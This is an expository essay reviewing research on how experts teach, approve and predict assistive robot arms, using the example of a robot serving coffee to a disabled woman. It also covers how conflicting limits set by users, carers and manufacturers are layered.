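Some people cannot push a robot arm to correct it. Quere's robot arm can take commands from a joystick or from electrical signals in the user's muscles, so they can correct it without reaching for it. The stop control also has to suit the user's abilities. Mészáros and colleagues' gamepad halts the robot when the user lets go of a trigger, which is a good choice for the young adults in their study. Someone with a weak grip would keep stopping the robot by accident, and a spasm could hold the trigger down when the user wants the robot to stop.

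For such a user, the robot should not count an uncorrected serving as a good one. Losey and colleagues' rule leaves the weights unchanged if nobody pushes the robot, which is the right default. A system that trained on every serving without a takeover would treat her inability to intervene as approval and grow more confident in movements she could not stop.

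## Expert approval of the robot's actions

An expert who approves each of a robot's actions can stop a bad one before it starts, whereas a person who corrects the robot steps in when its arm is already moving. Researchers who build robots for therapy have treated this kind of supervised autonomy as a compromise between full autonomy and remote control. The introduction to *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) calls full autonomy unrealistic and undesirable, because in some therapies every action has to suit the patient. It also describes remote control as unsustainable in the long term.

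### From proposal to training data

SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) is a method for teaching a robot through an expert's approval of its actions. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested it in two primary schools (*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, 2019). Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues adapted it for a gym (*In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot Deployment*, 2020). Both robots helped people by talking and gesturing, and neither carried anything near anyone's body.

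At first the robot has no policy. The expert watches the person the robot is helping and picks its actions on a tablet. The software stores each choice with the state at that moment, and soon begins to propose actions itself. The expert's response to a proposal determines what the robot does and what it learns.

| Expert's response | What the robot does | What the software stores |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an action unprompted | The expert's action | That action, with a reward of +1 |
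| Accepts the proposal | The proposed action | The proposal, with +1 |
| Cancels the proposal | Nothing | The proposal, with −1 |
| Replaces the proposal | The expert's action | The expert's action, with +1 |
| Does not respond | The proposed action, after a short delay | The proposal, with 0 (in the gym version) |

In the gym version, the robot carries out a proposed action if nobody responds, but doesn't treat that action as a good example to learn from.

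To choose its next proposal, the software gives every action $a$ a score. It finds the stored example of $a$ whose state $x'$ is most similar to the current state $x$, and multiplies the similarity by that example's reward $r$. With $n$ features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gym version uses

$$\text{score}(a) = r\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2\right)$$

The robot proposes the action with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold.

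Suppose a robot arm serving coffee to a woman can either bring the cup closer or ask whether she is ready. The state has two features, how full the cup is and how near her hand is. Her carer has accepted "bring closer" at (0.8, 0.2), cancelled it at (0.8, 0.9) and chosen "ask" at (0.9, 0.8). When the state is (0.8, 0.7), the most similar example of "bring closer" is the cancelled one, so that action scores −0.98. "Ask" scores 0.99, so the arm proposes to ask. If her hand is further away, at 0.5, the accepted example is more similar. "Bring closer" then scores 0.955 and "ask" scores 0.95, so the arm proposes to bring the cup closer.

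The carer's cancellation reliably stopped one movement. The arm used it to learn a boundary at 0.55, halfway between the accepted example and the cancelled one, though nobody chose that number. The carer can cancel again at 0.5 while he is watching, but once the arm acts alone, the boundary stays where the examples put it.

### Two limits on the robot's actions

Someone has to list the robot's possible actions before any teaching starts. Senft and colleagues gave the school robot 655 actions. It could move animals on a touchscreen, draw a child's attention to one of them, remind the child of the rules, or offer encouragement and congratulations. The list acted as a constraint because nothing the teacher did could make the robot go beyond it.

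The teacher limited the robot's possible actions through what she chose to demonstrate. She hinted at an answer by moving an animal close to its food, but never all the way there. When the robot later acted alone, it used only actions she had demonstrated. An action with no stored example has no score, so the software cannot propose it. This is stricter than behaviour cloning, which only makes undemonstrated actions unlikely.

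Neither limit controls when the robot uses a permitted action, and both depend on how much each action covers. For a robot arm that serves coffee, approving "carry the cup to her" would permit the route over her lap as well as the safe one. The carer could not approve the route step by step, because a twelve-second serving has 120 steps. Approval suits whole actions, such as lifting the cup or setting it down, and a safety filter or similar component has to control the path in between.

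### The school study

Senft and colleagues had 75 children, aged 8 to 10, play a touchscreen game about food webs with a small humanoid robot beside the screen. The children kept animals alive by moving them to their food. They played four rounds and took three knowledge tests. The researchers assigned 25 children to each of three conditions: a passive robot that only gave instructions, a supervised robot that learned from a teacher through SPARC, and an autonomous robot that used the resulting policy without the teacher.

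The teacher was a psychology PhD student who did not know the hypotheses or how the algorithm worked, though she later became a co-author. She taught the robot for a little over three hours in total.

The autonomous robot reproduced her timing well. The researchers measured the time between a child feeding an animal and each kind of robot action. For all five common kinds, the data were about five to eight times as likely with no difference in timing as with a difference. However, the robot did not reproduce how often she used each action. There was strong evidence of a difference for four of the five kinds, and the evidence for the fifth was inconclusive. The sample sizes in the tests imply that the robot took about 49 of these actions per child under supervision and 56 without it.

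Senft and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning method, which can reuse some stored examples much more than others. The teacher may also have contributed. She noticed that the robot rarely started certain actions, so towards the end she used them more often to make sure it learned them. How often she chose an action in those sessions is therefore an unreliable guide to what she thought a child needed.

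Children discovered more correct pairs of animal and food with either active robot than with the passive one. Their games also lasted longer with the supervised robot, but the evidence for a similar effect with the autonomous robot fell just short of the researchers' threshold. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that both active robots improved the game measures by 10 to 30%. But the children did not learn measurably more, gaining 12% of the knowledge they had lacked before the games when they played with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one.

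The researchers compared the robot only with a passive one, so they acknowledge that a hand-written or even a random policy might have done as well. They describe the learned behaviour as safe and useful from the outset, but do not report how many of the autonomous robot's actions the teacher would have cancelled. The study is good evidence that a robot can learn a teacher's timing from a few hours of approvals, but much weaker evidence that it also learns her limits.

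### The gym study

Winkle and colleagues wanted a robot that also treated each person differently. They worked with a fitness instructor on a robot coach for Couch to 5km, a British National Health Service running programme with 27 sessions. He helped design the robot in six meetings over five weeks, totalling about 12.5 hours. He took a researcher through a mock session with a draft of the tablet interface, explaining each choice, and later wrote most of the robot's phrases. He and the researchers chose 20 features for the state, including heart rate, speed, time since the last action and personality scores. The researchers later dropped two features based on facial expressions, probably because the treadmill's vibration blurred the camera image.

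Ten people aged 26 to 60 took part, and one dropped out midway. Of the 232 sessions, 151 were for teaching the robot, 32 ran on the learned policy alone, and 49 ran on rules the instructor had helped write. (The 2020 paper reports 28 autonomous sessions, but a later account gives 32.) The exercisers did not know when the robot had begun to act alone, and the instructor stayed in the room.

In the autonomous sessions, the robot used its actions in proportions very similar to those under supervision. The instructor said that two of the exercisers needed different approaches. The learned policy produced significantly different mixtures of actions for these two, whereas the rules produced almost identical ones. One exerciser said that the taught robot had become more accurate, for example in telling them to slow down when they were really tired. Winkle and colleagues conclude that teaching produced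 more appropriate behaviour than the rules, but call the results preliminary.

The rules also included fewer actions. The instructor left out jokes and the instruction to speed up, partly because he could not name conditions in which they were always suitable. A badly timed joke could spoil a session, and telling the wrong person to speed up could be unsafe. The taught robot could still use both actions, even when it acted alone, so its software had to infer from examples when it was safe to tell someone to run faster, which the instructor had been unable to specify. The paper does not count unsuitable or unsafe instructions, so it does not show how well the software did this.

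The robot also failed to learn when to keep quiet, although it had learned what to do and for whom. The software had no examples of doing nothing, so it made a suggestion every time it received a new state, twice a second. The researchers let through at most one suggestion every 10 seconds during teaching and one every 30 seconds in the autonomous sessions. The longer interval matched the rules.

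### A design method drawn from both studies

Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021), in *LEADOR*, turned this experience into a general method. The name stands for Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots, and the method has five steps:

1. Study the setting with the people who work there.
2. Choose the robot, decide what it will do, and agree how far the expert will stay involved in the long term.
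3. Agree the list of actions, the sensor readings and the teaching tool.
4. Have engineers build the system.
5. Let the expert teach the robot in the real setting, with the people it will serve, until the expert trusts it to act alone.

Experts often help with the early steps of robot design, and engineers then usually turn their advice into fixed behaviour. With LEADOR, the engineers build a teaching tool instead, and the expert creates the behaviour while the robot is in use. This proved useful in the gym when, as the runs became harder, the instructor asked for a cool-down at the end of each session. The engineers only had to add one more instruction to walk, and the instructor taught the robot how to support people during the cool-down.

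The school study used the teaching part of the method but not the shared design, because the researchers designed the robot themselves. Only the gym study followed the whole method, which was partly a description of what had worked in that study. The people the robots served did not help design them in either study. Winkle and colleagues acknowledge this in *LEADOR*, and suggest that an older person at home could be the expert and teach their own robot. The woman with the coffee arm would then be both the person at risk and the one who can veto the robot's actions, provided she can answer the tablet in time.

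### Teaching first, without a veto

Andriella, Torras and colleagues (*Introducing CARESSER*, 2022) wanted to avoid continuous approval because SPARC had not reduced the expert's work. Their robot learns from a therapist beforehand, then helps patients on its own. The patients sort numbered tokens on a board to train memory and attention. The robot chooses among seven levels of help, from telling patients it is their turn, through encouragement and hints, to handing them the correct token.

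The researchers first watched a therapist do this job with eleven patients. He had trouble finding the correct tokens and helping at the right time, and after about two hours he showed signs of fatigue and boredom. These observations support using a robot, but they also suggest that a therapist approving its actions all day would make mistakes.

The therapist teaches the robot by answering a questionnaire about each patient and by running sessions himself. In the questionnaire, he scores from 0 to 5 how likely events are, such as a correct move on the second attempt. A researcher labels the help he gives in the sessions. The software uses this information to build one statistical model of the patient and one of the therapist. It simulates many sessions between the two, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward and compute a policy for that patient.

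After each session with the robot, the software updates both models. A probability $P$ in either model becomes

$$P_{\text{new}} = 0.4\,P_{\text{old}} + 0.6\,P_{\text{session}}$$

Suppose the therapist encouraged a patient after 50% of first mistakes, and the robot did so after 20% in its first session. The new value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. After three sessions with the robot, the therapist's original figure has a weight of only 0.4³, or about 6%. His influence fades more slowly than this weight does, because the robot's behaviour started from his. But if the robot drifts away from his approach, its own sessions are then used as the evidence for what a therapist would do.

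Andriella and colleagues tested the system with 22 older adults who had mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment. They report that the robot's help eventually matched the therapist's preferences, so any such drift did not prevent agreement. They also found that patients' performance stayed stable across sessions, and was more stable than with the therapist. The aim was to keep performance stable so that the exercise was neither boring nor frustrating, and this result does not mean that the patients improved. All of them worked with the therapist before the robot, so practice may have affected the comparison. The researchers think this unlikely, since the patients already knew such exercises and had difficulty remembering numbers.

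The robot's limits come mainly from the list of seven levels and from fixed rules. For instance, it moves the correct token itself after a set number of mistakes, and calls the therapist if something unexpected happens on the board that it cannot correct. It receives information only from the board, because the researchers considered speech and image recognition too unreliable for these patients. A supervising therapist would notice at once if a patient said she was upset, but the robot gives her the same help as a silent patient unless her distress also changes her moves.

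### What approval costs the expert

In the school study, approval did not become less work for the teacher, although it was supposed to as the robot improved. The numbers of accepted proposals, rejected proposals and actions that she started herself stayed roughly constant over the 25 children.

Senft and colleagues published a log of one minute with the 23rd child, near the end of the teaching. The teacher accepted two of the robot's eight proposals, replaced two and answered "wait" to four. She took just over two seconds on average to respond. She rejected one proposed congratulation and gave one herself a second and a half later, after the child had fed another animal.

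Her diary shows how pressure affected her decisions. In the third session, she cancelled every suggestion to avoid inappropriate ones. In the thirteenth, she noticed that she had been automatically skipping good ones. She reported that the work became easier, and by the end she could type notes during sessions, but she still tended to reject valid proposals. If the software recorded these rejections as refusals, each one taught the robot that a good action was bad. The researchers blame the constant workload mainly on the robot proposing actions too often, which left her too little time to judge them.

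The expert's attention can also lapse. Towards the end of the gym study, the instructor would start one person's warm-up with the robot while still stretching with the previous person. *LEADOR* presents this as a sign of good cooperation between instructor and robot. It may have been, but the robot would have carried out any proposal he missed in those minutes.

Employers will be tempted to have one expert supervise several robots. In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues imagine a gym with a robot at every treadmill and one instructor for all of them. If the instructor had to approve every action of ten robots, and each robot proposed one every 30 seconds, he would have an average of three seconds per proposal. The school teacher needed two seconds per proposal when she was watching a single child.

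In *DREAM Lite*, Mazel and Matu (2019) describe a robot for therapy with autistic children. An earlier system needed a therapist and an assistant who supervised the robot. To make it affordable, they had the therapist do both jobs with a tablet, and removed the external cameras and microphones. This greatly reduced the robot's ability to make decisions, so the therapist had to make more of them while also watching the child. Mazel and Matu had recruited 68 children but had no results when they wrote. Their trial compares the robot with a waiting list, so it could show whether the therapy helps but not whether one person can supervise the robot properly.

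### When to keep the veto

The safety of expert approval depends heavily on what the robot does when nobody answers a proposal. Suppose the coffee arm makes four proposals per serving and serves three cups a day, or 4,380 proposals a year. One in 50 is unsafe, and the carer misses one in 20 of all proposals. If the arm treats silence as approval, as in SPARC, it carries out about four unsafe actions a year. If it waits for an answer, it carries out none of those, but it stops about four times a week until someone responds. Going ahead is reasonable for a robot that congratulates children, but waiting is clearly better for one that holds hot coffee.

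Without the expert, the robot carries out every action it proposes. In the logged minute, this would have included the six proposals that the teacher rejected or replaced. In both SPARC studies, the experts were still rejecting many proposals when the teaching ended, yet they judged the robot's behaviour favourably once it acted alone. In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues ask whether the experts would have objected to those proposals if they had not been able to reject them. The gym instructor said that the robot's suggestions could differ from his own without being wrong.

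An expert may reject a robot's proposed action because it is unsafe or because they would do the task differently. A high rejection rate may therefore reflect differences in style more than danger, and a few proposals may still be dangerous even when the rate is low. Separate buttons for "unsafe" and "not what I would do" would help the expert decide when the robot can act alone. The developer could then turn "unsafe" rejections into constraints and treat the others as preferences.

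The expert's presence also affected how safe people felt. One exerciser followed the robot's instructions "safe in the knowledge that there was some support there" if anything went wrong. That confidence depended on the instructor, so it would be misplaced if he left, even if the robot's behaviour did not change.

Each SPARC robot learned from one person, so its limits were that person's limits. Senft and colleagues asked for their study to be repeated with other teachers. The gym study comes closest, but it changed the task, the robot and the people served as well as the teacher. Neither study can show whether robots taught by two different therapists would behave similarly, or what one robot would learn if the therapists took turns teaching it and disagreed. It would also help if a second therapist could read what the first had taught the robot. In *Interactive Task Learning for Social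 Robots*, Tyshka and Louie explore structured teaching because they consider robots that learn from demonstration hard to interpret and too dependent on large amounts of data.

Language models would make approval harder if they composed the robot's sentences freely, because the expert would have to read each new sentence before the delay ran out instead of choosing from a list of checked phrases. A developer can avoid this by letting the model choose only from approved actions, much as the FEAST feeding robot allows only certain kinds of edit. The expert then only has to judge whether the action suits the moment.

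Winkle and colleagues suggest in *LEADOR* that an expert could begin by guiding the robot closely, then act only as a gatekeeper, and later supervise less. The expert need not reduce supervision of every action at once. After a few weeks, the carer could let the arm make its first movement, lifting the cup from the machine, without his approval, because nobody sits near the machine. He should still approve the final movement, setting the cup down, as long as the woman's hand might be where the cup comes down.

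## Whether people can predict a robot they have taught

A carer who stops approving a robot arm's movements has to rely on his own prediction of what it will do. He may feel sure of that prediction because he taught the arm, but a robot can be easy to predict in one way and hard in another. If he knows that the arm is taking a cup to a woman's right hand, he can try to predict its path. The woman sees only that the arm has started to move, so she has to work out whether the cup is coming to her or going to the middle of the table. Before the carer leaves the room, he also has to judge whether the arm can manage a taller cup that it has never carried.

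Roboticists often use "predictability" only for how well a robot's path matches the one people expect when they know its goal, and "legibility" for whether people can tell the goal from the motion. A teacher who is good at anticipating the path and recognising the goal can still be bad at predicting whether the robot will succeed in a new situation.

### Expected paths and readable goals

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) models the first two kinds of prediction by assuming that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function $C(\xi)$ measures a property of each path $\xi$, such as its length or jerkiness. Someone who knows the goal expects the path with the lowest cost, and the predictability of any other path falls off as $e^{-C(\xi)}$.

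An observer who doesn't know the goal reasons backwards from the part of the path already covered. For each possible goal $G$, the model compares the cost so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, with the cheapest path from the start:

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; P(G)\; e^{-\left(C_{\text{so far}} \,+\, C_{\text{rest}}(G) \,-\, C_{\text{direct}}(G)\right)}$$

The exponent is the detour that the robot would already have made if $G$ were its goal. The larger the detour, the less likely $G$ is to be the goal.

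Suppose the woman's hand in the kitchen is 40 cm ahead of the coffee machine and 30 cm to the right, and the middle of the table is 50 cm straight ahead. Both are 50 cm from the machine and equally likely beforehand. The cost of a path is its length in decimetres.

| First 10 cm of the path | Detour if the goal is her hand | Detour if the goal is the middle | Probability that it is her hand | Whole path to her hand |
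|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards her hand | 0 | 2.4 cm | 56% | 50.0 cm |
| Sharply to the right, then to her hand | 4.7 cm | 11.0 cm | 65% | 54.7 cm |

The exaggerated path lets her see sooner where the cup is going. But someone who already knew the goal would consider it only 0.62 times as likely as the straight path, so it is less predictable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that revealing the goal early can conflict with being predictable.

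Exaggerating a robot's motion helps people read its goal only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a planner could depart from the expected path. In their studies with novices, exaggeration within that limit made the goal easier to read, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. In the kitchen, the swing to the right needs a further limit because it might take the cup over the woman's lap.

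In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) found signs that predictable and legible motion improved performance and fluency in a task that people and a robot did together, and that people reported more trust and comfort. A planner can aim for such motion because it has an objective to optimise. A policy cloned from the carer is only as legible as his own movements, and he was probably thinking about the task rather than how easy his movements were to read.

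### Estimating expectations from demonstrations

The cost-based model assumes that the observer and the robot share a cost, although nobody can look up the cost in a person's head. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose using demonstrations instead. They treat the motion that a person would choose or endorse as evidence of what that person would find predictable. Software fits a probability distribution $p_H$ to the demonstrations for a known goal $g$ and situation $s$, then scores a robot's path of $N$ steps by its average log-probability:

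$$M_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi \mid g, s)$$

Corrections can refine the estimate. The software multiplies the probability of each path by the estimated chance that people would let the robot complete it without intervening, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is an invented example with twenty demonstrations:

| Route | Share of demonstrations | Chance of no intervention | Refined probability |
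|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop | 70% | 90% | 73.3% |
| Around the laptop and the fruit bowl | 25% | 90% | 26.2% |
| Over the laptop | 5% | 10% | 0.6% |

The carer's single lapse over the laptop now counts for very little, because people usually stop the robot when it tries that route.

Pagliarani and colleagues call both estimates proxies. They want researchers to test the estimates on new people and situations, and to compare them with how well people anticipate the robot, how surprised they are and how often they step in. They report no such experiment, but one is needed because a policy trained to imitate the carer's demonstrations will tend to score well against a distribution fitted to the same demonstrations, even if nobody could have predicted its behaviour.

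The proposal also allows uncorrected runs to count as evidence that the robot moved as expected, so every movement the woman was unable to stop would make it look more predictable.

Averaging can hide the event that matters most. If 119 of the 120 steps in a serving each have a log-probability of −1 and the other step, a sudden lunge, has −20, the average is −1.16. A slightly shaky serving with −1.2 at every step scores worse, although most people would prefer it. Pagliarani and colleagues ask researchers to report rare and extreme behaviour separately, since one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal runs.

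### Forecasting success and failure

Sena and Howard observed that designers of teaching systems often assume that the teacher can interpret what the robot has learned. The Georgia Tech group tested this assumption in a laboratory before planning its study of care providers. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate four statements about each task from 1 to 5, such as whether the robot would succeed and whether it had understood what they wanted. They divided the total by the maximum of 20 to get the expected performance, then ran the task on the real robot and recorded the share of checkpoints it passed. Misalignment is the absolute difference between the expected performance and that share.

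For example, if a carer rates every statement 4, the expected performance is 16/20, or 0.8. If the arm passes five of eight checkpoints, its actual performance is 0.625 and the misalignment is 0.175.

The scale is rough. The lowest rating on all four statements still adds up to 4/20, so a teacher who correctly predicts complete failure has a misalignment of 0.2. "I don't know" scores 0, so if the researchers applied the formula as they describe it, a teacher who gave that answer to every statement would have a perfect misalignment of 0 whenever the robot failed completely.

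The study had 48 participants with an average age of 26. They taught a robot arm by hand to set a table and to mix potting soil, and had up to 40 minutes for each task. The robot learned each skill from a single demonstration, using dynamic movement primitives. All participants could replay a skill on the real robot, and the four groups of twelve differed in what other feedback they received.

- One group had only the replay.
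- Another also had a language model, which commented on how they had divided the task into skills and on their demonstrations.
- A third had an augmented-reality headset instead. It showed an animated copy of the robot performing a skill in the room, on up to four objects at once.
- The last group had all of these.

After the teaching, the researchers tested the robots on the two tasks participants had been given in each domain, on two new tasks, and on the original tasks with the objects moved.

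| Feedback | Original tasks | New tasks | Objects moved | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 33.3% | 18.4% | 6.3% | 19.3% |
| Replay and language model | 46.2% | 31.9% | 15.6% | 31.3% |
| Replay and augmented reality | 42.8% | 27.8% | 25.1% | 31.9% |
| All feedback | 66.1% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 55.6% |

The figures are the average share of checkpoints passed. Over all tasks, the group with all the feedback did significantly better than each of the others, but it spent longer teaching than the groups that had only replay or replay and augmented reality. The useful part of the language model's feedback seems to have been its comments on the division into skills. Its comments on the demonstrations did not help, and it sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there, so the researchers left those comments out of their final system.

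Participants who received all the feedback also had lower misalignment than those who saw only the replay, both over all tasks ($p = 0.011$) and on the new and rearranged ones ($p = 0.007$). The difference was not significant on the original tasks, perhaps because everyone could watch the real robot attempt those. Misalignment also did not differ significantly between the full system and augmented reality alone. The paper gives test statistics for misalignment but no averages, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

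Moorman and colleagues correctly interpret the result as better alignment between prediction and performance, but this may be because the robots' performance moved closer to people's predictions, rather than the other way round. If everyone in the study had expected a performance of 60%, whatever feedback they received, the gap between that forecast and the group average would have been 41 percentage points with replay alone and 4 points with all the feedback, even though nobody had become better at predicting the robot. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing all four groups the same robot and asking them to forecast its results.

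Measuring trust cannot replace this test. People who used the headset and the language model more tended to trust the robot more, while those who replayed skills on the real robot more tended to trust it less. These correlations are weak (between 0.14 and 0.18 in size), and the analysis appears to count each person twelve times, once per task, which makes them look more certain than they are. Still, anyone who watched the real robot fail at most of its checkpoints would have had good reason to trust it less.

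The headset's animation assumes that every grasp succeeds and that the object then moves with the gripper. A carer could use it to check whether a hot drink would pass over the woman's lap, but not whether the cup would slip.

### Robots that show what they would do next

Previews and replays interrupt the teaching. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the robot indicate during each demonstration what it expected the teacher to do. The robot learned through inverse reinforcement learning. It kept several possible sets of reward weights, each with a probability, and used them all to predict the teacher's next action.

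A robot arm serving coffee might assign a 70% probability to the rule "put the cup on her right" and 30% to "put the cup in the nearest free place". If the probability that the carer would go to the right is 0.9 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second, the arm's overall probability that she will go to the right is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. The arm would then turn its camera to the right at 69% of full speed, moving more slowly to show that it is uncertain.

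In an online experiment, 87 people aged 22 to 71 taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught first without feedback and then with it. The researchers subtracted what the character had actually learned from what each teacher thought it had learned, so a positive number meant overestimation.

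The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner:

| Learner | Gap between estimate and reality | What the learner achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | Smaller for both rules | No clear change |
| Strong initial preference for the closest bin | No clear change | Improved |
| Unable to represent shape | Smaller for the shape rule | Got worse |

The last row may be the most useful for care. This learner could never learn the shape rule, and people who received feedback gave it more examples before they realised this. Their learner ended up performing worse, but they understood its limits better. A kitchen robot would have the same problem if its developer gave it no way to represent the distance to a lap. If its signals kept pointing across the woman's lap after a dozen demonstrations, the carer would have reason to stop teaching and ask for a fixed limit.

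The results were less encouraging with a real robot, which signalled by turning its head. Huang and colleagues did not explain the signal to the 17 students who taught the robot, and only nine understood it. The others thought that the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. Feedback improved the robot's learning and made the students' estimates more accurate for one of the two rules, but only among the nine students who understood the signal. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the head movement varied. Since everyone taught without feedback first, practice may also explain some of the improvement in both experiments. Developers should at least tell people what a signal means, and a person who cannot see the robot's head from a wheelchair or bed will need a different signal.

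*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) describes a system in which a headset displays the shelves where the robot arm might place a cup. When the choice is unclear, a vibrating wristband prompts the user to guide the arm up or down. A light on the table could replace the headset for someone who can't wear one.

### Motion that looks human

Robots that learn from people may also move like people, but this does not necessarily make them predictable. Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, collected 3,142 handwritten letters from 22 people and trained a simulated robot arm to write the alphabet. Another 21 people watched it and rated each letter from 0 (like the original font) to 100 (like human writing). The average rating was 71.5, and 81% of the ratings were above the midpoint.

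Participants also rated how far human-like motion affects predictability. The average was 3.52 out of 5, and participants disagreed more on this than on any other statement about working with robots. Trust averaged 3.24. These ratings are opinions about human-like robots, and nobody had to predict where the pen would go next. The study had no pre-programmed robot for comparison, and the ratings covered the finished letters as well as the movement.

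Handwriting is also a favourable case for prediction, because everyone knows how to write an "S", whereas there is no equally familiar way to bring coffee to a particular woman around a particular laptop. Speed influenced participants' judgements of human-likeness the least, but in the kitchen a robot that followed a familiar path at an unexpected speed could still make her flinch.

### People who did not do the teaching

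To test whether teaching a robot helps people predict it, researchers would have to ask people who taught the robot and people who didn't to predict what it will do. None of the experiments above did this. In the Georgia Tech and sorting experiments, everyone who judged a robot had taught it. The people who watched the handwriting had not taught the robot, but they rated it without predicting anything. The planned home study by Moorman and colleagues will measure misalignment over up to three visits, which could show whether carers' predictions improve with experience, but each carer will again judge a robot that he or she has taught.

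Teaching a robot probably helps the teacher predict it, if only because he knows which situations he demonstrated. The woman does not automatically have that knowledge, even though she is the one next to the cup. In the school and gym studies too, one expert taught the robot and other people interacted with it.

Personalisation can widen this difference. Perhaps the woman cannot feel heat in her left hand, so the carer has taught the arm to take a longer route and always put the cup on her right. He gives that route a probability of 0.9. Her son, who is visiting and sits on her right, expects the short route and gives the long one a probability of 0.1. When the arm takes the long route, the log-probability is −0.1 for the carer and −2.3 for the son, and the cup will come down where the son's elbow is. A robot therefore has no single predictability score, and a good score based on its teacher's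 expectations may be a poor guide to the risk to a guest.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations that reflect the expectations of bystanders as well as patients. This would reveal the son's mistake, but it would be better to tell him which route the arm takes than to make it take the shorter one he expects. *Explainable OOHRI* (Kari and Abtahi, 2026) presents an augmented-reality interface that uses colours, menus and labels to show what a robot can do with an object and why it can't do other things. That could help a visiting son who has time to put on the equipment. It would not help a grandchild who runs through the kitchen and needs a signal that works without preparation, such as a light where the arm will put the cup.

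### When the robot changes

Even the teacher's knowledge of the robot can go out of date. An arm might be able to fetch a cup from 18 of 20 places on a table, and the carer who taught it might know which two to avoid. If an update fixes those two places but breaks two others, he will still expect 90% success and the arm will still achieve it, so his misalignment will be zero. But he will be wrong about four places, and at two of them he will trust the arm and it will fail.

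Measures of overall success cannot show whether people can predict a robot they have taught. Pagliarani and colleagues draw on earlier research on automation to separate the overall match between trust and capability from two finer skills. One is distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time. The other is matching trust to each function, so that a person who has seen the robot grasp objects reliably doesn't assume it can hand them over safely. They also want researchers to report overestimates and underestimates separately.

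A robot can also become less predictable without any update, as its parts wear and its user grows more confident with each uneventful day. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that the most important case is the person who trusts a robot too much after many routine handovers, and that single-session studies cannot detect it. They do not measure this, but every experiment described above that measured people's estimates or trust did so within a single session.

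Questionnaires may also miss the problem. Pagliarani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a visibly faulty home robot as less reliable but still followed its irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests. They therefore recommend recording behaviour, such as how often people intervene, avoid the robot unnecessarily or pull away from it.

A constraint can make one part of the robot's behaviour predictable for everybody. If a safety filter keeps the cup away from the woman's lap, the carer can explain that rule to her son in a sentence, and the rule stays true after the policy is updated, as long as the filter and its sensors still work. But if the policy keeps generating movements that the filter has to block, the filter may intervene abruptly, and people who know where the arm will not go might still be startled when it stops.

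For everything else, the household could test its own predictions. After each update, the carer could repeat the same set of cold-water tests. Before each run, he, the woman and any regular visitor would separately write down which way the arm will go and whether it will succeed. If a run fails when someone expected it to succeed, the carer should go back to approving those movements himself until the arm passes that test.

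## Whose limits prevail: users, carers, manufacturers and the law

Everyone in a household may be able to predict what a robot arm will do and still disagree about what it should do. The user, her carer, her therapist and the manufacturer can each set a limit. A safety filter can enforce any of these limits, but someone has to decide which applies when two conflict.

### Disagreements over one cup of coffee

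Suppose the woman likes her coffee at 65 °C. Her hands sometimes shake, so the carer has set the arm not to serve anything above 50 °C. She knows she might scald herself and prefers that risk to lukewarm coffee. People without a disability make the same choice without asking anyone.

A therapist wants a patient to keep using her right arm and has set her robot to put the cup down 45 cm away. On a bad day, the patient asks the robot to put it at 20 cm. Both can appeal to the patient's autonomy. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (Wilson, 2022) divides autonomy into four overlapping parts: independence, choice, control over one's surroundings, and identity. The therapist's setting protects the patient's independence, while her request is a choice. Wilson wants a robot to give only as much help as a person needs to finish a task as independently as possible,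 which favours the therapist. But he warns that too little help can prevent someone from finishing, and that too much can make them feel controlled. The four parts help describe the disagreement, but Wilson does not rank them.

The household also has a rule that no hot drink leaves the coffee machine without a lid. Pressing the lid on takes 40 newtons, but the manufacturer has limited the arm's force to 30 newtons so that it cannot crush a finger. Both limits are meant to prevent injuries, but the robot cannot bring the woman her coffee while obeying both. Raising the force limit would let the arm close this lid but increase the danger to any hand near the gripper. It would be better to buy a lid that closes at 20 newtons.

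Learning from everyone will not by itself resolve such conflicts. Baraka and colleagues warn that conflicting feedback from different people can confuse the learning process. If half the training examples put the cup at 45 cm and half at 20 cm, a policy that minimises the squared error will put it at 32.5 cm, which nobody asked for. The household could not tell from the robot's behaviour that two people had disagreed.

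### Tightening freely, loosening within bounds

A layered arrangement keeps each person's limits separate. Every set of limits permits some actions $A$, and the robot may take only those that all the sets permit:

$$A = A_{\text{developer}} \cap A_{\text{therapist}} \cap A_{\text{carer}} \cap A_{\text{woman}}$$

Anyone can add a limit, which can only make $A$ smaller. People can remove limits they added, but only the developer can change $A_{\text{developer}}$. The FEAST feeding robot similarly lets users adjust only what its developers allow.

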